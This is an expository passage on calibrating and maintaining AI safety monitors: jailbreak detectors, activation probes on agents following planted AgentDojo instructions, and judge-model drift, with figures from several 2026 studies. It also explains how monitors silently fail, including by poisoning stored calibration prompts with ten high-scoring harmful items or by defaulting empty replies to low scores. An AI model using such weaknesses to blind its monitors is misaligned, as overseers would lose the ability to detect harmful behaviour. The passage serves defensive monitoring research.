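Developers often calibrate on tidy public data sets, which differ from what users type. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, with a 5% false-alarm budget. They then tested those thresholds on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users wrote. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. Its false-alarm rate on ToxicChat was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. On Llama 2, the same threshold caught 96.5% of attacks on average but also flagged 24% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. Calibrating on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to an acceptable level, but it also showed that the detectors missed many of the attacks in some families.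 These tests used single prompts, so they don't measure any effect of episode length.

The false alarm rate per episode also rises when episodes get longer, even if each turn looks the same as before, because every turn is another chance for a false alarm. If a threshold flags 5% of harmless ten-turn episodes and crossings are independent from turn to turn, a harmless episode of n turns raises no alarm with probability 0.95^(n/10).

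| Turns per episode | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode false-alarm rate | 5.0% | 9.8% | 22.6% | 40.1% |

If crossings cluster in the same episodes, the increase in false alarms is smaller. Developers can anticipate this problem by counting turns, which requires no labels. If episodes have become much longer, the old calibration set is out of date, even if nobody has complained about false alarms yet.

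### Dependent episodes and wrong labels

If a developer sets a threshold just above the highest score among 60 independent harmless conversations, it has only a 4.6% chance of exceeding a 5% false-alarm rate. But if the 60 conversations come from ten users with six each, and each user's conversations either all cross a given threshold or all stay below it, the set contains only ten independent observations. The chance of exceeding the 5% rate is then 0.95^10, or 60%. Real users are less consistent than this, but the developer should still count users as well as conversations.

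Labelling errors can also make a threshold too low. In an earlier example, harmful episodes labelled harmless pushed λ up. A judge model may make the opposite mistake and call the most suspicious-looking harmless episodes harmful, which removes them from the calibration set. If it removes the ten highest-scoring of 200 harmless episodes, conformal risk control allows eight alarms among the other 190. The threshold then flags 18 of the original 200, and the average false-alarm rate is about 9.5% instead of 5%. The guarantee still holds for episodes the judge would call harmless, but it doesn't protect users whose harmless conversations look suspicious.

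### A new model behind an old threshold

A probe reads the activations of one particular model, so an update to that model can shift every score. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set thresholds for 1% false alarms, and kept both unchanged when they replaced the model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 such tests and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

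The AUROC moved by at most 0.0058 in any of these tests. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged but pushes many harmless prompts over a fixed threshold. Among probes at various layers of the models, a check based on AUROC detected only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved. A better check ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimated the false-alarm rate from the mean and spread of their scores. It detected 92% of those cases and correctly passed 90% of the others.

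Recalibrating the threshold on the stored prompts restored the intended alarm rate in all nine tests where Shire and Kim report it, without new labels. However, the stored prompts need protection from tampering. At a 1% budget, a set of 1,000 prompts allows about ten alarms, so ten planted harmful prompts with very high scores use up that allowance. Thresholds recalibrated on the tampered prompts caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

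A scorer can also fail without any update. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested reasoning models as monitors with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. Three of them produced no valid score in 100 attempts, because the limit cut them off before they answered. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score hides this failure, and if the default is low, the monitor never raises an alarm.

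### Gao's audit of activation monitors

Gao examined whether good activation probes also make usable alarms. A developer first has to choose the unit for counting false alarms. If an agent tries a task three times and triggers a false alarm each time, that counts as three errors when the unit is the attempt, but one when it is the task. A reviewer who opens one ticket per task cares about the per-task false-alarm rate, which a threshold calibrated on single attempts doesn't limit.

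The audit covers four prediction problems, and only one concerns an agent doing something unsafe. Gao set the thresholds with the order-statistic rule at 95% confidence. The table shows monitors that combine activations with the visible text.

| What the monitor predicts | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: detected / false alarms | 10% budget: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
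| High-stakes request | 69 requests | 0.96 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Model will refuse | 372 requests | 0.93 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| Agent will follow a planted instruction | 100 cases | 0.80 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20% |
| Browser agent will fail its task | 23 task templates | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

("Harmless" here means that the predicted event doesn't occur.) The activation monitor missed more than a third of high-stakes requests at the 5% budget, despite an AUROC of 0.96. This was partly because the calibration set had only 69 requests. At that size the rule allows no calibration alarms, so the threshold was much stricter than 5%. The activations were still useful, because a text-only monitor detected 38% of high-stakes requests.

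A high AUROC can also be the wrong training goal. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well only at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach made detection worse at the 5% budget.

The planted instructions come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tools return text containing an attacker's commands. The probe that detected none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget averaged activations over the whole request. Its AUROC of 0.92 is for single attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with detection per case. Gao's main monitors did little better at the 5% budget. The text monitor and the last-token probe each detected two cases, and their combination detected one.

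At the 10% budget, false alarms were far above the target. The last-token probe flagged 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%), and the text monitor and the combination each flagged 15 (20.0%). The order-statistic rule is cautious and should have produced about four. Gao calculates a probability of 0.17% for 14 or more if calibration and test cases were independent draws from the same source. The two sets came from the same benchmark but involved different user tasks, which may have changed the scores. The cases also fall into only four groups of tasks, so they may not be independent of one another, which would make such a large excess less surprising. At the 5% budget, all the correct alarms and both of the text monitor's false alarms came from the group that uses the messaging tool Slack. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14% in that group and 2.7% overall.

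The browser benchmark had too few harmless cases to certify any threshold. Gao counts task templates rather than runs, because runs of the same template are not independent. The calibration set had 23 harmless templates, but the rule requires 29 for a 10% false-alarm budget and 59 for 5%. A developer who counted the 2,237 scored actions in the test runs might have thought there was plenty of data. Without a valid threshold, the monitor never raised an alarm, so Gao rightly does not count its zero false alarms as a success.

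### What ten attempts per case can show

In the AgentDojo test, the agent attempted each case ten times with some randomness in its choices. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt crosses the threshold and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does. Counting this way measures the burden on a team whose system retries tasks and whose reviewers handle each task once. It doesn't give the error rates for a single attempt or simulate a monitor that stops everything at its first alarm, because such a monitor would prevent the later attempts.

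The number of attempts makes a large difference. Gao also analysed each attempt separately, with a new threshold for each. At the 10% budget, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94% across the ten attempts. At the 5% budget, only four of the ten had enough harmless calibration cases to set a threshold. The finding that a probe caught none of 38 cases therefore can't be assumed to hold for an agent that runs each task once.

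The design also mixes the monitor's errors with the agent's randomness. Of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, 31 also had safe ones. The monitor scores each attempt just after the agent has read the planted instruction, when the attempts may still look nearly alike. If they do, a threshold that catches the unsafe attempts in a mixed case also flags its safe ones. A 5% false-alarm rate allows three false alarms among 75 cases, so even an ideal monitor could catch only the seven unmixed cases and three mixed ones under this assumption. At the 10% budget, the text monitor caught 22 cases with 15 false alarms, which is exactly the maximum for that many false alarms under the same assumption. The agent's randomness may therefore explain much of the trade-off between detections and false alarms, but it does not explain why the monitors caught two cases or fewer at 5%.

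### An alarm removes its own label

An alarm may stop a live episode before its outcome is clear, so a monitor's error rates in use can be very uncertain. Suppose a monitor stops 60 of 1,000 episodes, and 20 of the other 940 turn out harmful. The labels from those 940 episodes are consistent with all 60 alarms being correct, which would mean a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of zero. They are also consistent with all 60 being wrong, which would mean a detection rate of zero and a false-alarm rate of 6.1%.

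Recalibrating only on completed episodes lowers the threshold each time, because alarms have already stopped the harmless episodes with the highest scores. A first threshold at the 95% quantile flags 5% of harmless episodes. A second, set in the same way on the remaining 95%, flags 9.8% of all harmless episodes, and a fifth flags 22.6%.

Milder interventions cause a related problem, because the episode continues but its label no longer shows what would have happened without the alarm. The same problem arises in medicine, for example with the septic shock warning system discussed in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022). If doctors treat a patient after a warning and the patient recovers, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) therefore argues that the quantity to monitor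 has to be causal. For a safety monitor, that quantity is the outcome if nobody had acted on the alarm.

A developer can learn that outcome by randomly choosing a small share of episodes, say 1%, in which the monitor records alarms but doesn't act on them. Because these episodes are a fair sample of current traffic, the developer can use them to measure both error rates and to recalibrate the threshold. The drawback is that some detectable harm goes ahead. In the earlier example with 100 harmful episodes per million and 80% detection, a 1% share lets through about one additional harmful episode per million. That may be acceptable for phishing emails but not for help with a biological weapon. For such cases, the developer can instead continue a copy of the episode with a simulated user and isolated tools, but the labels then depend on the simulation.

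Human reviewers can also read a random sample of stopped episodes. They can judge whether harm had already begun, but they can't confirm an early warning of harm that never happened. They should see flagged and unflagged episodes mixed, without knowing which is which, so the alarm doesn't influence their verdict.

Reviewing only flagged episodes measures false alarms but not misses. Suppose a monitor flags 600 of 10,000 episodes, all of which run to the end. Reviewers read 100 flagged episodes and find 80 harmless, then read 200 unflagged ones and find two harmful. Scaling up gives 480 false alarms, 120 correct alarms and 94 misses, so the false-alarm rate is about 4.9% and the detection rate about 56%. But finding two harmful episodes in 200 is compatible with anything from 11 to 335 misses, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 26% to 91%. Reviewers can narrow this range by sampling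 high-scoring unflagged episodes more often, as long as they weight each episode by the inverse of its chance of selection.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Many teams use a judge model to supply the labels because human review is slow. If the judge becomes stricter after an update, the monitored system appears to get worse even though it hasn't changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the system has changed. Its experiments concern the quality of answers and summaries, not harm, but a judge that labels episodes as harmful could change in the same way.

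Li keeps a fixed set of *anchors*, 200 old items with human scores. After every few new items, the current judge scores a random anchor again. A decline in the product can't affect these old items, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. An e-process, the betting measure of evidence from Wald's test, follows this gap. Each anchor multiplies the evidence by

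1 + b(g_0 − g),

where g is the current gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, g_0 is its average at the start, and b is a bet chosen before seeing g. Separate processes look for higher and lower scores on each quality criterion. With five criteria there are ten processes, and an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the chance of ever wrongly blaming the judge to 10%.

A second monitor tests for falling quality in new items. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "system". If the anchors also trigger an alarm, earlier or within a set waiting period afterwards, the verdict is "judge". The table gives results for streams of 1,200 items in which any change came at item 300. The judge rescored one anchor for every five items, and the waiting period in the stricter-prompt test was 300 items.

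| What changed | Verdict counted | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "judge" (false alarm) | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| New version of the judge | "judge" | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt for the judge | "judge" | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Product got worse | "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

A common alternative is to repeat a significance test on recent judgements after every anchor, but this raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams of answers. The anchor method is far more reliable but slow. It took about 500 items to detect the new, slightly more lenient version of the judge.

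The perfect record of never mistaking the new judge version for a worse product is less impressive than it looks. The second monitor reacts only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge couldn't trigger it. Only the stricter prompt tests for this mistake, but in half of those 120 runs the product had also got worse, and Li counts "judge" as correct there too. A "judge" verdict therefore means that the team should check the judge first, and the product may also have got worse.

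The anchors also have to be rescored often enough to reveal a change in the judge before the other monitor signals a change in the product. With only 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, the method wrongly signaled a product change in 48 of 60 runs on answers where only the judge had changed. The change was artificial and made the judge much stricter.

Because the anchors never change, they can't reveal a change in traffic. Leong instead compares recent live scores with a reference sample. This comparison detected 87% of artificial shifts, after about 40 steps on average, without a false alarm on the matching unshifted stream. These shifts were fairly easy to detect because the shifted prompts were mostly harmful and the reference sample was harmless. On varied real traffic, false alarms about shifts were 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the detector on representative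 traffic. Shift detectors therefore depend on calibration data as much as the monitors they check do.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

A system can also learn its threshold during use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) does this to decide whether to release a model's answers to questions in medicine, law and other specialist fields. An automatic verifier later checks each answer. The aim is to keep the error rate among released answers within a budget α, which is a different target from the false-alarm rate.

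The method considers 15 candidate thresholds and keeps an e-process for each. For a threshold λ, only answers with scores up to λ count, because λ would release only those. Each such answer multiplies the evidence by

1 − b(F − α),

where F is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and b is again a bet. With α = 5% and b = 0.5, a correct answer multiplies the evidence by 1.025 and a wrong one by 0.525, so one error cancels about 26 correct answers. Once the evidence is high enough, the method certifies λ as safe. It releases answers using the highest certified threshold, and nothing before it has certified one.

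In 480 test streams from eight benchmarks, the share of wrong answers never exceeded the budget. It also stayed within the budget in five tests where the model kept training between rounds, while the method released at least half of the answers. These tests are weaker evidence about gradual change than they seem, because Khosravi and Huo lengthened the streams by repeating recorded answers in shuffled order. In 16 tests with deliberately unfavourable orderings, the method again never exceeded its budget, but it released nothing in nine of them, which contradicts the paper's claim that it kept releasing answers in every test.

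The basic version can only loosen its threshold because its certificates are permanent. If the model later gets worse, an old certificate may be wrong. Another version cancels all certificates at fixed times and starts again. Starting again takes about 100 to 400 rounds each time.

The method avoids the missing-label problem because the verifier also checks answers that the system withholds. If it checked only released answers, there would be no new evidence about thresholds above the current one, and the system could never loosen its threshold. Checking a random share of all answers, released or not, keeps the guarantee valid, but if that share is one in ten, certification may take up to ten times as long.

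This kind of feedback works much more slowly when harm is rare. With 15 thresholds, δ = 5% and the largest bet the method allows, certifying a 5% budget from scratch takes at least 247 correct answers in a row, and certifying a 0.1% budget takes about 12,800. Khosravi and Huo also assume that the verifier is always right, as it can be for arithmetic, but a judge of harmful conversations makes mistakes.
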